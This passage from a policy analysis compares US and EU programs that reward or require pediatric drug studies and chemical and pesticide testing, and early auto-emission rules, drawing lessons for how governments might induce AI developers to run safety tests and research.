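| New approval for use in children | No | No |

(The revenues are forecasts, because Sarpatwari and colleagues expect generic eribulin in 2027 and generic ruxolitinib in 2028. The patient numbers come from Love and colleagues.)

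The ruxolitinib request covered about four times as many patients as the eribulin request, but the reward was almost 18 times as large. If eribulin's trials cost $39 million, the average for the four drugs, the reward barely covered them. Ruxolitinib earned more because it has a much larger adult market, which doesn't affect what children's doctors can learn from the trials.

### Was the windfall worth paying?

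As the previous section predicted, a reward tied to sales paid the largest windfalls for best-selling drugs. The prediction that companies would study best sellers first was less accurate. Half of the 59 drugs from 2002 to 2004 had sales of $181 million a year or less. By the formula above, a drug with the median after-tax cost of $10.4 million needs sales of only about $66 million a year to break even, or $120 million if generics would have taken 55 percent of the market, which is why the makers of these lower-selling drugs took part. Six months of extra exclusivity is enough to attract companies with fairly ordinary drugs, so it overpays the makers of blockbusters.

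Sinha and colleagues suggest paying a fixed amount for each completed study, or having the government fund the research directly. Both would almost certainly be cheaper for the public. But Congress had already created a version of direct funding, and it barely worked. When a company declined a written request, the FDA could refer the drug to a nonprofit foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health. By the end of 2005, the FDA had referred nine drugs, and the foundation had not paid for studies of any of them. It had raised $4.13 million for children's drug studies, about a third of Li and colleagues' estimate of the typical cost of fulfilling a single written request. Exclusivity's main practical advantage over cheaper methods may be that it needs no annual vote on spending.

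Its defenders also argue that companies used the extra income well. In 2012, two academics and three employees of the drug maker Eli Lilly, which funded their work, estimated a gross benefit of about $360 billion from the research that the extra exclusivity had encouraged, not counting what children gained from better labels. An estimate that large depends on companies spending the extra income on more research, on that research producing valuable treatments, and on the value placed on a longer life.

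The first two assumptions are demanding. McKinsey's *Do Incentives Drive Pediatric Research?* puts the extra revenue since 1997 at $71 billion. If companies spent a fifth of that on research, about $14 billion, every research dollar would have to produce about $25 of benefit. Some drugs produce far more, but the projects a company adds when it has more money are likely to be less promising than the ones it would have funded anyway. A gross figure also leaves out what patients and insurers lost by paying higher prices.

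Even if the $360 billion figure were right, it would be a weak argument for this program. If drug company profits are that productive, the same reasoning would justify lengthening every patent without requiring anything in return. The argument would be weaker still for AI, because a developer could spend the extra profits on racing its rivals.

### Where the design failed

Exclusivity can't help much with a drug that has no market protection left to extend. GAO reports that companies generally declined requests to study such drugs because they had so little to gain. Many medicines that children take are old, so this gap was large, and Congress left it to public funding.

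The reward also gives companies a reason to wait. A company gets the same six months whether it studies children in the drug's second year on the market or its twelfth, and the money arrives only when the existing protection ends. At a 10 percent cost of capital, $36.4 million spent ten years before that date is equivalent to $94 million when the reward arrives, compared with $44 million if it is spent two years before. The FDA decided on exclusivity for the four drugs in Sarpatwari and colleagues' sample between 11 and 13 years after first approving them. Some of the delay is probably because childhood cancers are rare and trials enroll patients slowly, but doctors were treating children without the results in the meantime.

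Some companies collected the reward for poorly designed trials. Of six trials that compared several doses of a blood-pressure drug in children, three found that higher doses worked no better than lower ones. An analysis quoted in the Institute of Medicine chapter found that the failed trials used doses that were too close together, while the successful ones spaced doses widely and provided versions of the drug made for children. The FDA was also partly to blame, because its written requests let companies choose among trial designs. The National Academies' *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) reproduces those options. Later requests were often stricter, and some no longer allowed trials without a placebo.

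Blood-pressure drugs were still very profitable to study. *The economic returns of pediatric clinical trials of antihypertensive drugs* (2008) estimates a net return of 17 times the cost on nine of them, and even the least profitable returned four times its cost. So the written request let the FDA check that a company had done what it asked, but the check was useful only to the extent that the FDA knew what to ask for. A government that pays for a new kind of AI evaluation should expect to get its first few requests wrong too.

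Exclusivity can sharply raise the price of a drug people already use, as it did with the old gout drug colchicine, though colchicine's protection came under other rules, not the children's program. Several American companies sold colchicine without formal FDA approval. In 2009 the FDA approved a version from URL Pharma, which had run a one-week trial in fewer than 200 patients, and gave it three years of exclusivity for gout. The physicians Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that the price rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85, about 54 times as much. The FDA later ordered the unapproved versions off the market. The trial showed that a low dose relieved attacks as well as the traditional high dose and caused fewer side effects. But the public could have paid for a small trial directly, and patients and insurers would not have had to pay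 for it through the higher price of every pill.

### What could an AI developer have exclusivity over?

Exclusivity is valuable to a drug company because the FDA controls when copies may enter the market and buyers switch quickly once copies are available. Frontier AI has no equivalent of either. Models have no patent that expires on a known date. Developers of the leading models mostly keep the trained model secret, and rivals compete by training a different one. A model also loses commercial value quickly as better ones appear, so an extra six months of exclusivity at the end of its life would be worth very little.

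The closest thing to a generic drug in AI is a model that a rival trains on the answers of a more advanced one, a technique called distillation. A government could reward a developer for completing certain safety studies by banning others from distilling its model for a set period. Like the drug program, this would block copies and leave independent rivals alone. But leading developers' terms of service already forbid rivals to distill their models, and violators are hard to catch, especially abroad. A ban the government couldn't enforce would be a weak reward. If it could enforce the ban, it would have to leave untested models unprotected to preserve the incentive, even when the copier was a foreign competitor, and I doubt many governments would stick to that.

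A government could go further and give the first developer to finish its safety studies six months alone in a market, such as AI for biology laboratories, by keeping out independently built models. Developers would value this highly, but the public would lose more than it gained. Drug exclusivity deprives buyers of cheaper copies of the same molecule, whereas this would deprive them of different products, some of which might be safer. Because the right would go to whoever finished first, it would also raise the winner's share (π in Gan's model) and could speed up the race.

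The remaining candidate is the safety method itself. A developer that invented a better way to monitor or control its models could get an exclusive right to the method and license it to rivals for royalties, which directly addresses the spillover problem.

Suppose a method costs 20 to develop and is worth 6 to its inventor, 6 to each of three rivals and 2 to a fourth rival that cares less about safety. If everyone can copy it for free, the inventor would spend 20 to gain 6, so it won't develop the method. With a royalty of 5, three rivals pay 15 in total, which raises the inventor's gain to 21 and makes the method worth developing. But the fourth rival, which has the weakest safeguards, won't pay 5 for something worth 2 to it. The public loses out when that rival goes without the method, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing.

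The government could fix this by requiring every developer to use the method and setting the royalty itself. It would then have to decide what royalty is fair, and the inventor would argue for a high one because rivals would have to pay it. The government would also have to refuse exclusive rights over methods already in general use, to avoid repeating the mistake made with colchicine.

Patents on safety research also face practical obstacles. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, so many mathematical and software methods may not qualify. A rival could use a patented training method inside its own data center without anyone outside noticing. Developers now publish a good deal of safety research for free, and the prospect of royalties could lead them to withhold some of it.

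Royalties therefore look most useful for tools that are expensive to develop, that rivals want and that an inspector can detect in use. They would give developers little reward for running a known test like the Active Site trial, and none for delaying a release.

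## What happened when children's drug studies became compulsory?

In December 1998, about a year after Congress created the exclusivity reward, the FDA issued the Pediatric Rule, which required companies to study most new drugs in children. The FDA argued that a voluntary program would leave many drugs, age groups and diseases unstudied. This was mostly a forecast, since one year was too short to judge the reward and the agency had drafted the rule before the reward existed. A court struck the rule down in 2002, and Congress replaced it the next year with the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

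### A rule the FDA had no authority to make

The Pediatric Rule required a company to test each new drug in children unless it could justify a waiver. A company could get a waiver by showing that the studies were highly impractical, for instance because too few children had the disease, or that the drug would probably be unsafe or ineffective in children. If a company refused to comply, the FDA could ask a court for an injunction or a fine, and in rare cases it could withdraw the drug's approval.

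The lawsuit came from three advocacy groups, including the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, rather than from drug companies. The FDA repeatedly told the court that manufacturers weren't complaining. Companies may have been content because a study they did to comply with the rule could also earn them exclusivity.

Kennedy (2002), the federal judge in the case, ruled for the three groups in *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*. American law requires a company to prove its drug safe and effective for the uses that the label prescribes, recommends or suggests. The FDA argued that a label "suggests" use in children whenever doctors commonly give the drug to children, even if the label says that nobody has established its safety for them. Kennedy rejected this reading, which would have let the FDA regulate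 every common unapproved use of a drug. He also held that Congress had already chosen an "incentive scheme" and the FDA could not override it with a "command and control approach". He acknowledged that the rule might be the better policy, but he could decide only whether the FDA had the authority to issue it.

The judge treated Congress's choice of a reward as a decision against a mandate, and a court could read a reward for AI safety research the same way. Legislators who want to start with a reward can avoid this by stating in the law that regulators may still require the same work.

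According to KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule*, the Bush administration soon backed legislation to restore the rule. Congress passed PREA in December 2003.

### What PREA requires

PREA applies when a company seeks approval for a drug with a new active ingredient, use, form, dosing schedule or route of administration. The company must study the drug in children who have the disease named in its application. Generic copies and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt.

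The FDA can grant a waiver, which cancels some or all of the studies, or a deferral, which lets the company sell the drug to adults first and finish the children's studies by a set date. It can later extend that date. GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011) found that the FDA granted most of the waivers and deferrals that companies requested between September 2007 and June 2010.

Deferrals are often sensible. Adults would otherwise wait years for a drug that already works for them, and it can be safer to learn more about a drug in adults before giving it to children. But when the FDA grants a deferral, it gives up its strongest threat, which is to refuse permission to sell the drug.

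When a company misses a final deadline, the FDA sends it a noncompliance letter. The company has 45 days to reply, and the FDA posts the letter and the reply on its website. *After Months of Silence, FDA Returns to 'Name and Shame' Strategy* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that the FDA published a large batch of letters in 2013, then only five more before a gap of over six months. A company can avoid a letter by asking for an extension before the deadline, unless the FDA denies the request.

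### How many studies companies finished

*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete evaluation. The FDA approved 552 new drugs from 2011 to 2023 and required children's studies for 179 of them. The paper excludes 13 drugs that companies later discontinued and follows the other 166, with their 338 studies, to the end of 2024.

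By then, the original deadlines for 222 of the studies had passed. Companies had finished 54 of these studies (24.3 percent) on time and another 68 late. They had obtained extensions for more than half of the 222, averaging 2.9 years. The original deadlines were already generous, since studies were planned to take an average of 5.6 years from the drug's approval.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
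| Studies finished 5 years after approval | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| Studies finished 10 years after approval | 92.0% | 59.5% |
| Drugs with all studies finished (planned) or any results on the label (actual), 10 years after approval | 90.4% | 52.8% |

Some of the delay is because these trials are hard to run. Few children have any given disease, and once a drug is on the market, their families can get it without joining a trial. Of the studies that were due or overdue, companies finished 71 percent of those measuring how children's bodies process a drug, which tend to be simpler, but only 47 percent of those testing whether a drug works.

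The public records don't show whether delays come from difficulty or neglect, though. The FDA grants about 70 percent of requests for extensions, and the reasons it publishes are as vague as needing more time to prepare a report. For rolapitant, a drug for chemotherapy nausea, the FDA required two children's studies in 2015, changed them in 2019 and dropped them in 2020, without publicly explaining why.

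Unfavorable findings took the longest to reach doctors through drug labels. When the studies led to a new approval for children, the label changed an average of 5.7 years after the drug's original approval. When they showed that the drug was unsafe or didn't work in children, the average was 8.3 years. Companies have less reason to hurry with a finding that might reduce sales than with one that lets them advertise a new use, which could explain the gap. But only seven drugs had label changes for unfavorable findings, compared with 45 for new approvals, and those seven may have been harder to study.

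### Letters without fines

McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, examined 137 studies required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019 and found that 65 had fallen behind schedule at some point. The FDA had sent letters about nine of these delayed studies. Companies later finished two of the nine, and the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

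The FDA was less negligent than nine letters for 65 delays might suggest, because it may send a letter only after a company misses the final deadline, and some of the 65 had missed only earlier milestones or had obtained extensions. The letters went to companies that had failed even to get an extension, so their poor record afterward doesn't prove that letters never help, though it suggests that a letter alone isn't enough when a study is in serious trouble.

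The FDA's public table *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* now has 207 entries, the latest from August 2026. Salix Pharmaceuticals received letters about its constipation drug Trulance in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, possibly about different studies. Three weeks after the fourth letter, the FDA gave the company an extension.

Until 2026 the FDA had little else to threaten. Congress had barred it from fining companies over late children's studies, although it could fine them over late studies in adults. The law also prohibited the FDA from withdrawing a drug's approval because a children's study was late. The FDA could have treated the drug as mislabeled and asked a court to seize it or stop its sale, but that would have taken a useful medicine away from adults.

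Companies finished 55 percent of the studies that had come due. They would have finished almost none if they had responded only to fines. The prediction that a mandate produces studies only where firms expect a penalty was therefore too strong, unless "penalty" includes displeasing a regulator whose approval the company will need for its next drug. Some companies also wanted permission to market their drugs for children, or could earn exclusivity with the same research.

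The table of letters offers a little evidence that a continuing relationship with the FDA matters. Genentech and Gilead, both large companies with many products, received letters in May 2024 and had met the requirements by December. Athena Bioscience, a much smaller company, received one letter about its liquid version of the painkiller tramadol in 2024 and two more in 2025. But the table shows no resolution for a letter that the FDA sent to Sanofi, another large company, in 2021.

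### The 2026 law

In 2012, a National Academy of Sciences panel suggested that Congress consider fines for unreasonably late children's studies (Medical Xpress, *Federal laws have enhanced pediatric drug studies*, 2012). Congress acted on the idea 14 years later, in a law of February 3, 2026. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) reproduces the old and new versions of the clause. Under the new version, the FDA must first send a noncompliance letter, give the company 45 days to reply and review its answer. If the FDA then decides that the company has not shown due diligence, meaning a serious effort to do the study, it can seek fines and criminal penalties. It still can't withdraw the drug's approval, and it can't impose these penalties if the company has stopped selling the drug.

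The due diligence test suits research whose success nobody can guarantee. A company can't force families to enroll their children, so penalizing every missed deadline would punish some companies for bad luck. An AI law that required work on an open question would need a similar test. But the FDA must now judge how hard a company tried, and its record on extensions suggests it tends to accept companies' explanations.

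The fines may also be too small. The House version of the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the fines for late adult studies to late children's studies. It capped them at $10 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. The median cost of the trials behind an exclusivity award was $36.4 million per drug, so a company that compared only these two figures would pay the fine. The threat of criminal charges or repeated proceedings could still persuade it to run the trials.

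It is too early to see any effect. The House version applied the penalties only to failures that occurred at least 180 days after the law took effect. If the final law kept this delay, failures before August 2026 can't be penalized. The FDA must now list any penalties in its reports to Congress, which will make the threat easier to evaluate.

Karst, a lawyer who has written about these programs since 2000, objects that required studies can cost so much that a profitable drug becomes "effectively worthless". The fifth firm in the earlier example has this problem, since a strict mandate forces it to run a study that isn't worth its cost. Waivers are meant to prevent this, but they depend on whether a study is feasible and useful, not on whether the drug's sales are low.

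Karst also describes how a company might avoid the required studies. Since generic drugs are exempt, it could seek approval for a generic copy of its own product, give up the original approval and keep selling the same medicine under the same brand name. He knows of no company that has done this, and the FDA might not allow it. But heavier penalties make such workarounds more attractive, and an AI law that exempted some kinds of model would similarly tempt developers to relabel their models as exempt.

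### Europe's agreed study plans

The European Union has combined a mandate with a reward since 2007. Before a company can apply to sell a new medicine, it must agree with a committee of the European Medicines Agency on a plan for studies in children, or get a waiver. A company that completes the plan and updates the product's label gets six more months of patent-like protection, whatever the studies found. Medicines for rare diseases get two more years of market exclusivity instead.

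The requirement lets a company apply for approval in adults with only an agreed plan for studies in children, not finished studies. Hwang, Tomasi and Bourgeois (2018), in *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials*, followed 326 trials required for 122 medicines that the EU authorized from 2010 to 2014. Companies planned to finish three-quarters of the trials after authorization. They later postponed half of the 326 trials, by a median of 2.2 years, and by November 2017 they had completed 38 percent. They had completed every planned trial for only 21 of the 122 medicines.

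Companies completed 86 percent of the trials they had planned to finish before authorization, compared with 23 percent of those planned for afterward. The gap is consistent with refusal of permission to sell being the strongest threat, but it exaggerates the threat's effect. The later trials had less time to finish, and some were not yet due when Hwang and colleagues stopped counting. Companies also presumably scheduled the easiest trials first. The gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for the type of trial and the kind of medicine, but those adjustments don't correct for the later trials having less time.

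Even so, the gap matters for AI because a new model can be obsolete within a year or two. A study that arrived three years late would describe a system that few people still used. Mandatory tests of a frontier model would be of little use unless developers completed them before its release or very soon afterward.

Trial plans also changed after companies had agreed to them. The agency approved changes to the size of 83 trials, 60 of which became smaller. Some reductions may have been good science, since a smaller trial exposes fewer children to risk and is easier to complete. But a regulator that counts only finished trials would miss any information lost by making them smaller.

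The European reward was small compared with what companies had to spend. *Changing incentives to ACCELERATE drug development for paediatric cancer* (de Rojas, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 study that put the cost of the requirements to industry at about €2.1 billion a year, or €16.8 billion from 2008 to 2015. The study valued the rewards from 2007 to 2015 at €926 million, less than 6 percent of that cost. The estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from eight products and because many rewards would arrive only when older patents ran out. But in its early years the European system was mostly a mandate with a modest payment at the end, and the payment did not prevent long delays.

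*Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that companies had completed 60 percent of plans by 2019 and that 55 percent of plans qualified for the extension. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Hwang and colleagues' finding that all trials were complete for 17 percent of medicines in late 2017, especially since a count of all plans would include many recent ones. The European Commission's 2020 evaluation concluded that the law had stimulated research for children but had failed to direct it to neglected areas such as childhood cancer and the care of newborns.

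### Childhood cancer

American law had the same gap. PREA requires companies to study a drug in children for the disease it is meant to treat in adults, and children don't get lung cancer. Yet a lung cancer drug may work by blocking a molecule that also drives a tumor in children. Many cancer drugs also escaped PREA because it exempts drugs for rare diseases. Exclusivity did little to fill the gap. By February 2022, it had led to only 17 label changes for children's cancer drugs in about 20 years, according to de Rojas and colleagues.

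Under the RACE for Children Act, which took effect in August 2020, a company must study an adult cancer drug in children if the drug acts on a molecule that is substantially relevant to a childhood cancer, even if the adult disease never occurs in children. The 2026 law, which also renewed a voucher program for rare children's diseases, lets the FDA require studies of some drug combinations as well. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act* notes that this new power covers only applications submitted at least three years after enactment, so from 2029.

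AI legislators face a similar choice. They can require tests based on what a developer says its model is for, or on what the model can do. A rule based on stated purpose would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that can help with virology, just as PREA did not cover lung cancer drugs.

### Comparing the two American programs

Comparing the 60 percent of PREA studies that companies had finished after ten years with the success rate of the exclusivity program is misleading, because companies choose which studies to do for a reward, and a drug counts as a success in that program only when they finish. Suppose ten drugs need studies in children. Offered a reward, companies accept six requests and finish five studies, a completion rate of 83 percent. Under a mandate, companies must study all ten drugs and they finish six studies. The completion rate is lower, at 60 percent, but one more study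 gets done.

The number of products studied is more informative. GAO counted at least 130 between September 2007 and June 2010, 80 under PREA and 50 under the exclusivity program. All 130 labels gained new information about children, but GAO counted only products whose studies were finished and reviewed. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that 768 products gained new information about children from 2002 to 2019, 63 percent through PREA alone, 21 percent through exclusivity alone and 16 percent through both.

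PREA has therefore covered more products, including some whose makers would have declined a reward. But it isn't three times as valuable, because it applies automatically to a new tablet or syrup of a familiar drug, and some of the resulting studies address fairly small questions. In a written request, the FDA can ask about any use of a drug that might benefit children, including uses the company has no plans to market. The evidence behind the antidepressant warning came mostly from studies done for such requests. Neither program leads to many studies of old drugs that no longer have market protection, unless a company applies to sell a new version.

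Both programs were slow, although PREA at least sets a deadline, counted from the drug's approval. No one appears to have compared similar drugs under the two programs, so it is unclear which is faster.

The difference in public cost is much clearer. McKinsey's estimate of $71 billion in extra revenue from exclusivity comes to more than $200 million for each of the 327 drugs that have earned it. Patients, insurers and government health programs paid most of that through higher prices. PREA pays companies nothing, although they may recover some of the cost by charging more for new drugs or decide not to develop a few of them. PREA also needs competent officials to run it, and GAO found that the FDA was not keeping overall records of the applications subject to the law and could not say how many products companies had studied.

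When Congress renewed both laws in 2007, it asked why the government should reward companies for studies that the FDA could simply require, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*. Of the 273 studies that companies completed between September 2007 and June 2010, 71 counted under both laws, as Zisowsky and colleagues report. If the companies would have finished those 71 anyway, the public got nothing extra from the reward. But PREA carried no fines at the time, and the prospect of exclusivity may have led companies to finish some of them.

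The 2026 law weakens that argument for paying twice. If the FDA uses its new power to fine companies, it can reserve exclusivity for research that PREA doesn't require, such as studies of a drug's other uses in children. If the FDA doesn't issue fines, exclusivity may remain the main reason to finish a required study on time.

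## How did environmental law get firms to test and innovate?

Unlike new medicines, industrial chemicals and cars were sold for decades without a regulator's approval, so environmental regulators had to get companies that were already selling their products to do research. Most AI regulators start from the same position.

Some environmental laws call for data from companies about the hazards of an existing product, which is like running a known test on an AI model. Others push companies to invent cleaner technology, which is more like working on an open research question.

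### Four ways to get data on chemicals

| Program | What starts the testing | What happens if data are missing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | The regulator shows that a chemical may be risky or that exposure is high | The chemical stays on sale | Companies under a test order, which can share the cost |
| High Production Volume Challenge (US, 1998) | A company volunteers | The chemical stays on sale | The volunteers |
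| REACH (EU, 2007) | A company wants to sell a chemical | The company may not sell it | Companies registering the same chemical |
| US pesticide law | A company wants to sell a pesticide, or the regulator asks for more data | The regulator can refuse or suspend the product | Companies selling the same ingredient |

### Showing risk before asking for data

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers industrial chemicals but not drugs, food or pesticides. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews under the act in 1979, about 62,000 industrial chemicals were already on the market, and companies could keep selling them.

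To order a test, EPA had to issue a regulation. It had to show that existing data were inadequate, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in large amounts. So EPA needed to know a lot about a chemical before it could make anyone study it. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that finishing such a regulation took 2 to 10 years and that EPA had required tests this way for only 185 chemicals. In 1994, EPA officials estimated that issuing one cost the agency $68,500 to $234,000. Even at the lower figure, issuing a separate regulation for each of the 62,000 chemicals would have cost more than $4 billion before any testing began.

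By 1991, EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed 13 of them, according to GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program*. In 1998, EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. Only 7 percent had data on all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behavior, and 43 percent had none.

Another part of the law may have made this worse. A company that learns its chemical poses a substantial risk must tell EPA immediately, but it has no general duty to find out. The disclosure model described earlier predicts that such a rule will discourage testing. EPA officials told GAO that companies typically didn't test new chemicals voluntarily, although the cost of testing could explain that on its own. (A later section covers EPA's amnesties for late data.)

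A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it and submit any data it had. EPA then estimated the chemical's toxicity from others with a similar structure. If EPA was concerned by the result, it could restrict production until it had better data. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 of the 32,000 new chemicals they submitted, sometimes after EPA asked for tests. An EPA official told GAO that companies may have doubted they would earn back the cost. Some of these chemicals may have been dangerous, but others may have been harmless and not profitable enough to test, which would be a loss.

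Congress rewrote the law in 2016, partly because of long-standing concerns that EPA couldn't get enough information, as Yen and Bowers explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021). It made three main changes to testing and review:

- EPA must pick high-priority chemicals and evaluate the risks of each within three years.
- EPA can demand tests by issuing an order, which is quicker than writing a regulation. If it needs the data for a risk evaluation, it no longer has to show first that the chemical may be dangerous.
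- A company must wait for EPA's decision before it makes a new chemical. Under the old law, it could start after 90 days if EPA did nothing.

The power to issue orders has produced little testing so far. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* had 15 entries in April 2026, or about one and a half a year since the reform, compared with about seven a year under the old system. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the new orders support detailed reviews of a few chemicals, but a faster procedure clearly wasn't enough to produce much testing. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* describes drafting an order as "complex and resource-intensive". For two flame retardants, EPA accepted existing information in place of some of the tests it had ordered, so part of what it wanted was already available.

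EPA must still be able to justify each order in court. In March 2022 it ordered companies to test whether 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals, harms reproduction in quail. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024), a federal appeals court threw out the order because EPA had relied on material it hadn't made public. Four and a half years after naming the chemical a high priority in December 2019, EPA again had to explain why it needed the quail study.

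An AI law would have the same weakness if a regulator had to show that a model might be dangerous before demanding tests. The company would hold most of the evidence, and the model would probably be obsolete before a court ruled.

Even EPA's present powers may not last. More than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

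### Asking for volunteers

In 1998, EPA, two industry associations and the campaign group Environmental Defense launched the High Production Volume Challenge. They asked companies to sponsor about 2,800 of the chemicals made or imported in the largest amounts and to publish basic hazard data on each. A sponsor could gather existing studies, predict a chemical's properties with a model or run new tests.

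By June 2007, companies had sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, according to EPA, about 12 times as many as EPA had covered with test regulations by 2005. But sponsoring a chemical only meant promising data on it, and companies could keep that promise with research they had already done, so the program may have led to more publication than new testing. Publication was still useful, especially when the results showed that a chemical was safe, because companies generally had no duty to report such results.

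Sponsors were harder to find for the rest. GAO counted more than 300 chemicals without a sponsor in 2005 and over 200 a year later. In 2012, EPA was still proposing regulations to deal with the last 45 (Denison and Tracy, *No orphan left behind*, 2012). Nobody could say whether these chemicals were more dangerous than the others, because the data needed to compare them were missing.

The program also covered a fixed list of chemicals. Environmental Defense Fund's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004) reports that more than 700 additional chemicals had reached high volumes since 1998 and that companies had sponsored only about 100 of them. Richard Denison, the group's senior scientist, nevertheless called the program "incredibly successful". A fixed list would be a bigger problem for AI, because a pledge to test particular models would go out of date within months.

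### No data, no market

Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a metric ton of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. To register, the company must supply safety data, with more tests for larger volumes, even if ECHA has no reason to suspect the chemical is dangerous.

Companies responded by submitting many files. By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 of them, or 23.5 percent, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). That implies a total of about 68,500.

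Many of the files were deficient. In 2016, ECHA made 183 new checks and had to ask for more information in 168 of them, or about 91 percent, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report*. The nonprofit Food Packaging Forum reports that 151 of 222 fell short in 2017, or 68 percent, and about three-quarters in the following year's review.

These shares probably overstate the problem, because ECHA mostly checks chemicals it is already concerned about. But this selection can't explain the whole problem. A study by two German government agencies found that only 31 percent of high-volume chemicals had compliant registrations.

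Deficient files still contained some data, though. The gaps were mostly in data on birth defects, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term harm to aquatic life, and several of these require long animal studies. REACH seems to have been much better at getting companies to provide cheap data than expensive data.

In practice, companies needed a file to sell a chemical, but the file could be weak, because ECHA registers a chemical once its file looks complete and checks the quality later, if at all. When ECHA demanded better data, it usually got them. ECHA counted 1,235 compliant outcomes among the 1,442 evaluations it had concluded in roughly its first ten years of checking (86 percent), though this leaves out cases that were still open.

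### Suspending pesticides and sharing the bill

American pesticide law makes it risky for a company not to provide safety data. A company must submit data to get a pesticide approved, and EPA can demand more after approval. Under *Title 7—Agriculture § 136a*, the company then has 90 days to show that it is arranging to get the additional data. If it doesn't, EPA can suspend the product. The company can ask for a hearing, but the hearing mainly covers whether it did what EPA required, so EPA doesn't have to prove that the pesticide is dangerous.

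This threat is more believable than the threat to withdraw a medicine over a late children's study, because several companies often sell the same pesticide ingredient. If EPA suspends sales by a company that won't help pay for a study, farmers can buy from the others.

Companies that need the same study can split its cost, and an arbitrator sets the shares if they can't agree. Regulators can suspend the product of a company that refuses to take part. A later competitor that relies on the study must offer to pay for it, at least for some years. The company that runs the study first can therefore recover part of its cost, which directly addresses the spillover problem.

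Cost sharing could work for some AI tests too. In the earlier invented example, the Active Site biology trial cost $1.9 million and was worth $1.25 million to one developer. The real trial used models from three developers. If they had split the bill, each would have paid about $633,000, which could have made the trial worth its cost without a reward or a fine. A shared trial would probably have been worth less than $1.25 million to each developer, because each would have learned less about its own model than from a separate trial, but that value could fall by almost half before any of them lost money.

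This works for trials with large fixed costs. It would work less well for studying how one company's model reasons internally, because rival AI models are different systems, whereas rival pesticides can contain the same molecule.

Pesticide law also includes a reward that resembles the one for children's drug studies. For ten years after EPA first registers a new pesticide, competitors need the original company's permission to use its data in their own applications. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), a company can extend this period by registering the pesticide for minor uses, such as crops that cover too few acres to justify the cost of testing. Every three minor uses add one year, up to three years. Each use must also meet a test of need, for instance that farmers lack enough effective alternatives.

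The pesticide reward improves on the drug reward in two ways. A company that does more work gets a longer extension, and it must register the minor uses within seven years of the original approval, so it can't put off the work until its protection has almost run out. But like the drug reward, the pesticide reward is worth most to the makers of best sellers.

### Where should the burden fall for AI?

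For known tests of frontier models, the pesticide rules look like the best of the four designs. A company that doesn't supply the data loses sales, and officials spend their time reading studies instead of proving that they need them. But a slow or overcautious regulator can keep useful products off the market, and companies in a fast-moving industry would complain about this.

The poor quality of REACH files is a limited warning for AI, because an AI regulator would have far fewer reports to read. ECHA could never have read 68,500 files closely before letting companies sell their chemicals. There are only a few frontier developers, and each releases a handful of major models a year, so a regulator with enough skilled staff could examine every test report before the model's release. If it checked only that a report existed, it should expect reports as poor as the files ECHA received.

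### Why carmakers might hide an invention

Regulators often base pollution limits on what companies can already achieve. In the early 1960s, California required exhaust controls on cars only after a minimum number of developers had demonstrated devices that worked at a reasonable cost.

That gave carmakers a reason not to demonstrate that any device worked. Suppose a device adds $50 to the cost of a car and buyers won't pay extra for it, since most of the exhaust harms other people. A carmaker that proves the device works will have to install it in every car, but if none of them does, they all save the $50. An independent supplier has the opposite incentive, because a requirement would create customers for its device. In 1964, California approved four devices from outside suppliers. The carmakers, which had wanted more time, then announced that they could meet the standard with their own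 equipment on 1966 models.

Keeping quiet about pollution controls works only if every carmaker does it. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of cooperating since 1953 in "hindering and delaying" the technology. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* points out that the federal government had itself encouraged the companies to work together on the problem. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it from others.

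The companies settled that year without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. The case shows that the incentive worried the government, but it is weaker evidence that carmakers acted on it. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

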